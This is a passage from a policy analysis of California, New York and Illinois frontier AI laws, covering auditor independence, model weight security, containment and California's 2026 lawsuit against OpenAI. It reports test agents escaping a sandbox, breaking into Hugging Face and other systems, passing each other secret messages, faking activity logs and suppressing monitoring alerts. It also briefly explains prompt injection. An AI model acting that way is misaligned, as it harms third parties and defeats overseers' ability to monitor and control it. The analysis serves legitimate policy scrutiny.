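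TechNet warned that California's standards would add to a patchwork, because Ohio was considering its own plan for verification organizations and Connecticut had a pilot programme. That objection became weaker when legislators removed the two-level standards and required the agency to align its criteria with existing ones where practicable.

A related worry is that private auditors will make subjective judgements with serious consequences for a company. Two competent firms could easily disagree about whether a safeguard was adequate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a decision about which information was relevant to its conclusions on risk, made while evaluating the four companies, as "a subjective judgment call". But financial auditors and building inspectors also use their judgement, and the law still relies on them. Illinois requires AI auditors to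 disclose their methods, which lets other experts challenge a poor conclusion, and neither state lets an auditor fine a company or block a release.

### Auditors who need to be invited back

In both states, companies may pay their own auditors. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Banning payment for a particular result does not solve this, because an auditor can still want the company to hire it again.

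Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its act and could collect money for audits in much the same way. A state could also assign the auditors by drawing up a list of qualified firms, choosing one for each company and changing the assignment every few years. Neither Illinois nor California has adopted these ideas.

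Having the state assign auditors would remove the most obvious reason for an auditor to please its client. But the state would need enough expertise to judge the audit firms, and it would have only a handful of qualified ones to choose from. Companies would also have to show their secrets to auditors they had not chosen. These problems seem easier to manage than those of a market in which companies can replace a critical auditor, at least once a few more firms exist.

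A common fund or state assignment would not make evaluators fully independent, because they would still depend on companies for access. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no payment for its work with developers, though companies have given it access and computing credits. Its Frontier Risk Report says that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected the project's design. For example, METR offered participants a "silent exit" option. It also sent them a draft a week before publication, though it says this was for notice rather than approval. METR, to its credit, disclosed these concessions, but a less careful evaluator might not.

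Illinois's law helps by requiring a company to give its auditor the materials needed for the audit, although the company can still choose a different auditor. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

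Auditors also need employees who will talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear could weaken an audit whatever the reason for the dismissals. Illinois's new whistleblower section protects employees who report dangers to certain people and agencies, which do not include the auditor.

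## Security of model weights, test environments and public systems

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to describe their security practices and follow them, but let each company decide how strong those practices should be. Weak security is most dangerous for model weights, because a developer cannot undo the theft of its weights.

### Why theft is permanent

A developer can close the account of a criminal who misuses a chatbot, and if users find a way around the chatbot's safeguards, the developer can often fix the problem for everyone at once. Neither remedy works on a stolen copy of the model, because it runs on the thief's own computers. The thief can also pass the copy on to anyone.

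The cost of training a model makes its weights worth stealing. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief could produce a billion tokens for under $5,000. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

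RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites news reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak seems to have led to a catastrophe, but the leaked models were much weaker than today's.

The size of the weights helps defenders a little. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying them would take 23 days, and the security team would have a much better chance of noticing.

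### What the laws require for weights

The California, Illinois and New York laws use the same clause, which requires a large developer's framework to cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether the threat comes from inside or outside the company. As with the framework's other subjects, the company only has to describe what it does. None of the laws specifies which attackers the practices should be able to stop.

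New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to carry out the cybersecurity practices it describes, but does not require those practices to be good enough to prevent the theft of a model. A company that promised only strong passwords and locked server rooms, and provided both, would apparently comply. The New York State Senate's announcement of the act overstated this requirement when it claimed that developers must "implement cybersecurity to prevent model theft".

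Another problem is that none of the laws defines "unreleased". Most leading companies let customers use a model over the internet without publishing its weights. If "unreleased model weights" means weights that the company has not published, the clause still covers these models. If it means the weights of a model that is not yet on sale, the clause stops applying once the model launches, even though losing the weights would be no less dangerous then. The first reading makes far more sense, but a short definition would have removed the doubt.

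Companies may also redact their published frameworks to protect their cybersecurity. This is reasonable, since a full description would help an attacker, but the redactions may leave the public with very little information about this part of a framework. Starting in 2028, Illinois's auditors will be able to read the unredacted version and check whether the company keeps its promises.

New York came close to setting a substantive standard. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the June bill that Hochul's amendment replaced, would have required developers to describe "reasonable" protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". Courts would have had to decide what was reasonable, but a company would have struggled to defend a plan that would stop only amateurs.

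### Thefts that nobody has to report

In all three states, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The National Law Review (2026) lists "certain unauthorized access to frontier-model weights" among Illinois's reportable incidents without mentioning this condition, so a reader could easily assume that most thefts must be reported.

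In a hypothetical case, a foreign intelligence service copies a company's weights in January and sells them to a criminal group, which uses the model in November to help make a poison that injures two people. The company knows about the theft in January but has no duty to tell the state. The theft becomes reportable in November, but the company may never learn that the poisoners used its model, so the state would probably receive no report.

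New York's June bill would have required a report in January if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a federal definition of a critical safety incident that includes unauthorised copying of weights, and that clause does not mention injury. Because Anthropic would itself have to comply, its proposal makes it hard to argue that such a reporting duty would be too heavy.

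A more serious objection is that the reports could reveal how an attacker got in. But the states already exempt incident reports from public records requests, and the form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. An early warning would give police and public health officials time to prepare for someone using a model without safeguards, though it would not recover the weights.

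### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
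| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

Each security level (SL) includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, a company keeps weights only on its servers and hires outsiders to test its security. These measures do little against a dishonest employee, so SL3 lets staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and requires two independent layers of defence. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data. SL5 has to stop attackers whose expertise is "years ahead of the public state of the art", according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for AI data centres at that level.

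Even a relatively open company is difficult to place on this scale. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, gives the company's goal as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but does not name a RAND level. Most attackers are opportunists, so SL2 might meet that goal, though Anthropic may well mean something stronger. The company calls its current protections ASL-3, a level on its own scale that is not equivalent to RAND's SL3. It introduced them in May 2025 and says it has been improving them since. The roadmap also states that the company cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

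Anthropic has become less willing to promise a higher security level by itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's 2026 safety policy, reports that SL4 is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. That argument is partly self-serving, but it is also a good reason to put a security standard in law, which would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

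*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed that federal agencies be able to set and enforce standards, including minimum safety measures. None of the three state laws gives an agency that power over security, though California's November 2026 proposals include baseline standards. The legislative findings in California and New York both state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but neither law requires due care.

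Turning RAND's levels directly into law would be difficult. RAND says its lists of measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it acknowledges that experts disagree about which real systems meet them. A company could also follow every item on a list and still leave a weakness that an attacker could exploit. It would be easier to require each company to state which attackers its weights are secure against and to let an auditor test that claim. Customers and legislators could then compare companies, and a company that exaggerated would risk violating the ban on misleading statements.

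Even excellent security for model weights would not protect the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers. An employee can sometimes give these away in a brief conversation, and the states' clause on weights does not mention them. This omission is less urgent than the missing duty to report stolen weights, because a thief with only this knowledge would still have to pay for a training run.

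### No standard for containment

Weight security mostly keeps people out of a company's systems, whereas containment limits what a model can reach while its developer trains, tests or uses it. Some measures, such as a limit on outgoing data, would hinder both a human thief and a model trying to copy itself elsewhere. But a company could guard its weights perfectly and still give a model under test an open internet connection. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test without needing to steal any weights.

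The three laws treat this subject as part of "internal use". A large developer must cover the risks of such use in its framework and send the state summaries of any assessments every three months, unless it uses another schedule. New York and Illinois require the state's agreement to a different schedule, while California only requires the developer to tell Cal OES which one it has chosen.

None of the laws sets a containment standard. They do not require a company to disconnect a test from the internet, keep valid passwords away from the model, record what the model does or make sure that someone can stop it. A company has to do these things only if it promises to in its framework.

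It is also unclear whether a test counts as internal use. The laws do not define the term, and a company could argue that it covers only models that help staff with their work, and that testing is part of development. The definition of catastrophic risk includes development, so the rest of the framework should deal with dangerous tests, but the regular summaries to the state cover only internal use.

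The laws may also leave a gap for models still in training. Suppose a company is a quarter of the way through a training run planned to use 3 × 10^26 operations. It is already a frontier developer, because the laws count companies that have started such a run. But the model has used only 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and the laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26. If the partly trained model escaped and hurt someone, the company might argue that it had no duty to report the incident. A court could reject this argument as contrary to the purpose of the law, but a clearer definition would rule it out.

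The best argument against a strict containment rule is the burden it would place on developers. They need to know how agents behave with real tools, and a completely isolated test can miss this. Anthropic's roadmap illustrates the practical difficulty of isolation. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much productivity it would lose, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the physical security needed to accompany them.

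Anthropic also aims, by January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Such monitoring is probably cheaper than isolation and would catch some escapes early, but it does not by itself stop a model from acting.

Short of a full technical standard, a state could start by requiring large developers to disclose, confidentially if necessary, whether agents in their riskiest tests can reach the internet, who is monitoring them, and how quickly that person can stop them. New York's new office might be able to require this under its power to add reporting duties, but it would have a much weaker claim to authority over the barriers used to contain the agents.

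### Water utilities, hospitals and state agencies

When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, its House sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, said that attackers had already used AI against "a municipal water and drainage utility". In WTOP's report of the remark, he did not name the utility, give a date or describe any damage. Without those details, the remark is weak support for a law about catastrophes, because it could refer to anything from an attacker using a chatbot to write a fraudulent email to the billing office to one using an agent to take over the pumps.

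Public systems were vulnerable before AI made attacks easier. RAND cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American critical infrastructure. With AI, less skilled attackers might be able to do the same, or skilled ones might attack many more places at once. Anthropic says it has already seen "coordinated, sophisticated efforts" to misuse its systems for espionage. That is good evidence that capable attackers find AI useful for spying, but not that it would help them disrupt infrastructure such as water supplies.

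The frontier laws would do little to help a utility under attack. If a criminal used a model to break into a utility's systems and ten people fell ill, the developer would probably not have to report it, because a human directed the model and the harm was far below the catastrophic threshold. The developer would have to report the incident if an agent had escaped its control and made the same ten people ill.

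Even then, the warning might not reach other utilities. California and Illinois let officials send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Neither list includes cities, which run many water systems, or private hospitals. Officials could presumably still give a general warning without sending the report. The New York State Senate's text is better on this point because it lets the office share reports with "other governmental entities", which should include a city utility.

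The three laws regulate the companies that build frontier models, so they set no security rules for the AI that state agencies buy. Those rules come from procurement policies and from each state's chief information security officer, who typically sets standards for executive agencies and helps them respond to attacks. Texas, for example, requires many of the cloud services its agencies use to be certified by a state programme called TX-RAMP.

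A cloud security certificate is useful but was designed for ordinary software. An AI assistant that reads emails from the public may follow harmful instructions hidden in them, a problem known as prompt injection. The damage is limited if the assistant can only draft replies, but if it can also change benefit records, a stranger might be able to change them too. An agency should therefore restrict what the assistant can do, even if the company that hosts it is secure.

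States could also use their contracts to fill some gaps in the frontier laws. An agency could require its AI supplier to tell it promptly about any theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt. Large developers might refuse one small agency but would find it harder to refuse a whole state.

A security officer's authority usually doesn't extend to a city water department or a private hospital. Local bodies have relied heavily on federal help, some of which has shrunk. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center warns state and local governments about attacks and helps them respond. On September 30, 2025, the federal cybersecurity agency ended its funding agreement with the nonprofit that runs the centre, and the centre moved to paid membership. The small towns that most need free help seem the most likely to go without it.

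The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021, provided $1 billion over four years. States had to pass at least 80 per cent of their grants to local governments. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, so an equal split of that 80 per cent would have given each less than $9,000 in total, which would not pay for one security specialist for a year. The last instalment was for the 2025 fiscal year, and any later grants need new money from Congress.

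## The 2026 agent incidents and California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Four months later, the state's attorney general sued the company under two general laws that do not mention AI.

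### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had given its models a set of hacking problems, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off, to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Agents running on these models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

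In its reconstruction of the attack, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between July 9 and 13, or two or three a minute, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. According to the account of Hugging Face's analysis in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, but the agents found weaknesses much faster than a human could.

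The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. OpenAI found that the agents had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services. Containing and investigating the intrusion must have cost Hugging Face money, but surely nothing close to $1 billion.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages on how the agents had worked together, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had asked for the outside review but limited its scope. The review covered July 7 to 13 according to Fortune, or June 26 to July 13 according to Mission Local. Both periods exclude May, when the behaviour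 behind the attack first emerged, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The reviewers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Meta also disclosed a breakout.

### SB 53 and an attack without injuries

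A developer must report an event to Cal OES if it fits any of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the attack against all four in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They ruled out three and had doubts about whether the remaining one applied.

Unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Hugging Face stores the weights of many models, and the attorney general alleges that agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. But this category would not apply even if an agent had copied a frontier model's weights from either company, because nobody was hurt.

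The incident comes closer to qualifying as harm from a catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which matches two of the three kinds of conduct in the act's definition. But the attack was too small to qualify. Because it injured nobody, the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion. If Hugging Face had spent $5 million on the clean-up, that would have been 0.5 per cent of the threshold.

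Loss of control is the most natural description of what happened, and OpenAI could hardly deny it, but the loss-of-control category also requires death or bodily injury.

That leaves deception, the only category that requires no injury. It applied only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the test was not designed to elicit deception, and the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

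When Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This is good evidence of deception, because a developer relies on those logs to see what its agents have done. A lawyer for OpenAI might still question whether the false entries were meant to defeat monitoring.

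Commentators disagree about the condition on evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's text supports their reading. SB 53 exempts deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", whereas OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking.

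Arnold and Llerena consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. They argue that most improvements in AI increase the possible consequences of an agent's actions, and that an attack with little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of a disaster. However, hundreds of agents had cooperated in an attack on a real company, and OpenAI itself wrote that the incident implied "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". A sceptic could reply that the attack revealed an existing danger rather than an increased one. The act does not settle what counts as an increase.

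On the evidence available by the end of August, the attack was arguably reportable as deception and did not qualify under any other category. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, had already said at an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it does not explain why this attack fell outside the deception category.

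The gap was partly deliberate. Late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature analysis. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because that bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about risk under that bill.

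### What the companies told the state

OpenAI voluntarily announced its role in the attack, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. Reports to Cal OES are confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI also sent one as a precaution.

Attorney General Rob Bonta received more information and opened a formal investigation. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

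According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Attorney General Bonta's office several times, but the office says the company has not answered its "detailed questions". Both claims could be true, since OpenAI could have given several briefings without answering those questions.

Much less is public about Anthropic's dealings with the state. The company published its three cases on July 30. In September, Bonta said his office was examining both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to TheWrap. Anthropic's statements to his office and Cal OES do not appear to be public. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the breakouts at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta triggered SB 53. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to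 date if anyone is actually complying" with the act.

### The complaint of November 16

Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI Group PBC, the business, and OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The complaint also names 100 "Does", placeholders that let the state add people or companies later. All of its allegations are unproven.

The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while using an improperly secured environment to test models it knew were dangerous. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly reported 27. It says agents also gained access to systems connected with RubyGems, a library of shared software, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In June, agents allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government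 websites, including a health statistics portal.

Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but OpenAI's count of 80 includes every loss of control in testing, not just attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Some of these incidents may have affected nobody outside the company. The difference between 80 and 27 is also weaker evidence of dishonesty than it seems. It would matter a great deal if OpenAI had presented 27 as the complete total, but much less if it had called those 27 the most serious cases or the results of an unfinished review.

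Some allegations concern events after the attack, when OpenAI had already strengthened its security. On September 20, an agent in a training run allegedly got out again and used an outside chatbot. The complaint says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. These later events are probably the state's best argument for a court order, because they suggest that the danger did not end in July.

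OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

Part of this reply may help the state. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, it is harder for OpenAI to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. OpenAI could answer that most labs recognised the problem only afterwards, when they checked their records.

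### Public nuisance and unfair competition

A nuisance in California law is something that harms health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It is a public nuisance if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time, as a factory might by filling a town with smoke. The state must also show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant caused it or helped to create it. Judges weigh the harm against the social value of the activity. According to International Business Times UK, California argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing.

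California courts have applied the doctrine to much more than smoke. In 2017, an appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for home interiors when they knew it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. The case helps Bonta because it treats a company's business decisions as the source of a nuisance, but it is an imperfect precedent because the paint was already on the walls of a great many homes.

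Florida has also accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, in a suit over ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls the approach unusual. Florida should find it easier than California to show that a considerable number of people are affected, since so many use ChatGPT. It may have more trouble proving that ChatGPT caused a particular user's injury, whereas OpenAI admits that its agents attacked Hugging Face.

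Bonta's other claim relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He needs to prove only one of the three:

- A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, such as a ban on entering computer systems without permission.
- A practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. Courts have used several tests, and one of them weighs the harm to the public against the company's reasons.
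- A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

If OpenAI told the public that it always tested dangerous models under constant supervision, when its staff knew that agents had been getting around the controls since May, Bonta could win the fraud part of his case without proving that Hugging Face lost money. He would have a harder time with a general statement that OpenAI takes safety seriously, because courts tend to treat such vague praise as ordinary advertising.

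### Foreseeability

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had chosen to test hacking ability with the usual filters off. A day before announcing its role in the attack, the company disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

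OpenAI can reply that the agents exploited a flaw nobody knew about. Arnold and Llerena found it "hard to imagine" that the company expected its agents to escape or to carry out such a sophisticated plan. But courts usually require only that a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not every step that led to it, so OpenAI's ignorance of the flaw may not excuse it.

A general warning that AI might hack other companies is weak evidence about a particular test in July 2026. The events of May and June matter much more, and the state will need to show who at OpenAI knew about them. The outside reviewers had agreed not to look into the company's failures, so their report does not show who knew. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

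### Harm to the public

Harm to the public may be the weakest part of the nuisance claim. The agents attacked one company, Hugging Face, and opened five datasets, which looks more like a wrong that the company itself could sue over. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and in OpenAI's first announcement its chief executive thanked the company for its help.

Bonta has two ways around this problem. He can ask the court to consider the incidents together, since agents allegedly entered several outside systems over a few months and the Australian portal held sensitive health information. Even together, the incidents might not have harmed a considerable number of people, and Australian patients may not count as part of the Californian public. He can also rely on future harm, since the lawsuit raises the possibility of agents hacking power grids and hospitals. A court can order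 a company to prevent a nuisance that has not happened yet, but it will want convincing evidence that the threat is real and fairly close. The alleged escape in September would help show this, although using a chatbot without permission is much less serious than shutting down a hospital.

The Unfair Competition Law claim fits the facts better because it does not require harm to a whole community, and it is probably Bonta's strongest claim.

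### Responsibility for what agents do

No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, people would call it espionage and it would probably violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Prosecutors can't charge a model, and they would struggle to find anyone at OpenAI who intentionally did this.

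Bonta avoids the problem by suing over decisions that people at OpenAI made about which models to test, how closely to watch them and what to tell the public. When he announced the suit, he dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed the company's culture. This approach is sensible because a court can judge the company's precautions without deciding whether an agent has intentions.

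The comparison with water is imperfect, because water follows well-understood laws and OpenAI's agents searched for a way out. That difference seems to be a reason for more care, at least once the company had seen the agents do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This misalignment may explain the attack, but it does not excuse the company if it had good reason to expect such behaviour.

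### The penalty and the injunction

If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the requested penalty of $2,500 per violation would come to:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

That is a trivial amount for OpenAI. But a court might count violations differently, since the law does not define a single violation. Counting one for each of the 700 agents in the attack would bring the total to $3.5 million, and counting one for each of the 17,600 recorded actions would bring it to $88 million. A judge could also treat the whole attack as one violation.

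Misleading statements could lead to a much larger penalty because a single statement may reach millions of people. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising law, for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each misleading communication. If a judge found that OpenAI had deceived 100,000 Californians about its testing and counted each person as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million for each defendant.

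Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained through unfair competition and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits could be hard to calculate because OpenAI never sold the research model that was mainly responsible. The state would have to trace profits to something else, such as the time OpenAI saved by testing carelessly or subscriptions it sold with misleading promises.

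An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could matter more than any of these payments. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. If a company ignores an injunction, the judge can hold it in contempt and keep raising the fines until it obeys.

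### General law in place of an AI statute

Bonta relied on general law largely because of gaps in SB 53. The attack probably wasn't a reportable incident, and SB 53 requires developers to keep their tests secure only if they promise to in their frameworks. He might have used the act's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, which carries a much higher penalty. But he would have had to connect OpenAI's statements to a danger large enough to count as catastrophic under the act, which the Unfair Competition Law does not require.

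California also had reasons not to wait for the federal government or other states. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has opened an investigation of the whole industry, but Myrow points out that such investigations can take years. A coalition of 15 states has demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, mistakenly describes the experimental model as one OpenAI had "released". As OpenAI's home state, California is in a better position to sue over how the company builds and tests its models.

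Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit might also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side must hand over relevant evidence during discovery. Bonta could obtain internal messages from May and June, but a settlement before trial could keep much of this evidence from the public.

However, a lawsuit is a poor way to make rules for an industry. If Bonta wins, the judge will have to decide what secure testing means using evidence from two opposing sides, and the order will bind only OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta also had breakouts and could carry on as before, though they would be foolish to ignore the result. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out does not show that the company acted lawfully, but it is a good argument for a statute that applies to every large developer.

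The suit may also lead other developers to keep fewer records or publish less about their failures, because much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports and from what the company told investigators, including the figure of 80. Bonta could answer that his office can subpoena records and that misleading the public carries its own penalty, but a subpoena is useful only if the company wrote something down and the state knows to ask for it.

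A legal duty to report such incidents would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer avoid trouble by staying silent. In September, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend SB 53's reporting rules to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Their recommendations were due on November 16, the day Bonta filed his suit.

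## California's November 2026 proposals

Newsom asked for wider reporting rules in an executive order he announced on September 18, 2026. According to CalMatters, he also asked the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES in the order how state law could require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the frameworks that SB 53 requires, and a "kill switch" for emergencies. SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, had included outside audits and a shutdown capability.

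The two agencies responded with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report that Newsom released on November 18. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), credits the report to the Government Operations Agency, which consulted Cal OES and four outside advisers. The advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI and law at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who once advised the US AI Safety Institute.

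The report is not law, and California cannot currently order a company to shut down a model in the way it proposes, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes. Only the legislature can create that power. The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk. According to CalMatters, the report's coauthors argue that a system of qualified auditors will later make it easier to test models for other harms. That is plausible for discrimination, but hardly for job losses, which nobody can measure by testing a model.

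### Standards written by the state

SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own safety rules. Under the November plan, the state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency that companies would have to meet during training, development and deployment. The state would refer to national and international standards when writing them. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours and strongly supports the plan, says the report also approvingly cites the work of the group Guidelight AI Standards.

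Newsom's announcement promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", which would include a student with a chatbot start-up. Wiblin and UA.News both say the standards would bind only large developers of frontier models. Their version seems much more likely, because continuous outside oversight would bankrupt most small companies, but the bill will have to specify which developers are covered.

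Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests, and could replace an outdated test without waiting for a new statute. If the state required companies to protect their model weights from organised criminals, a verifier might hire hackers to spend six weeks trying to steal a decoy file. But another might give the hackers only two days, so the state would need people who could spot a weak test.

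### Continuous oversight and the burden of proof

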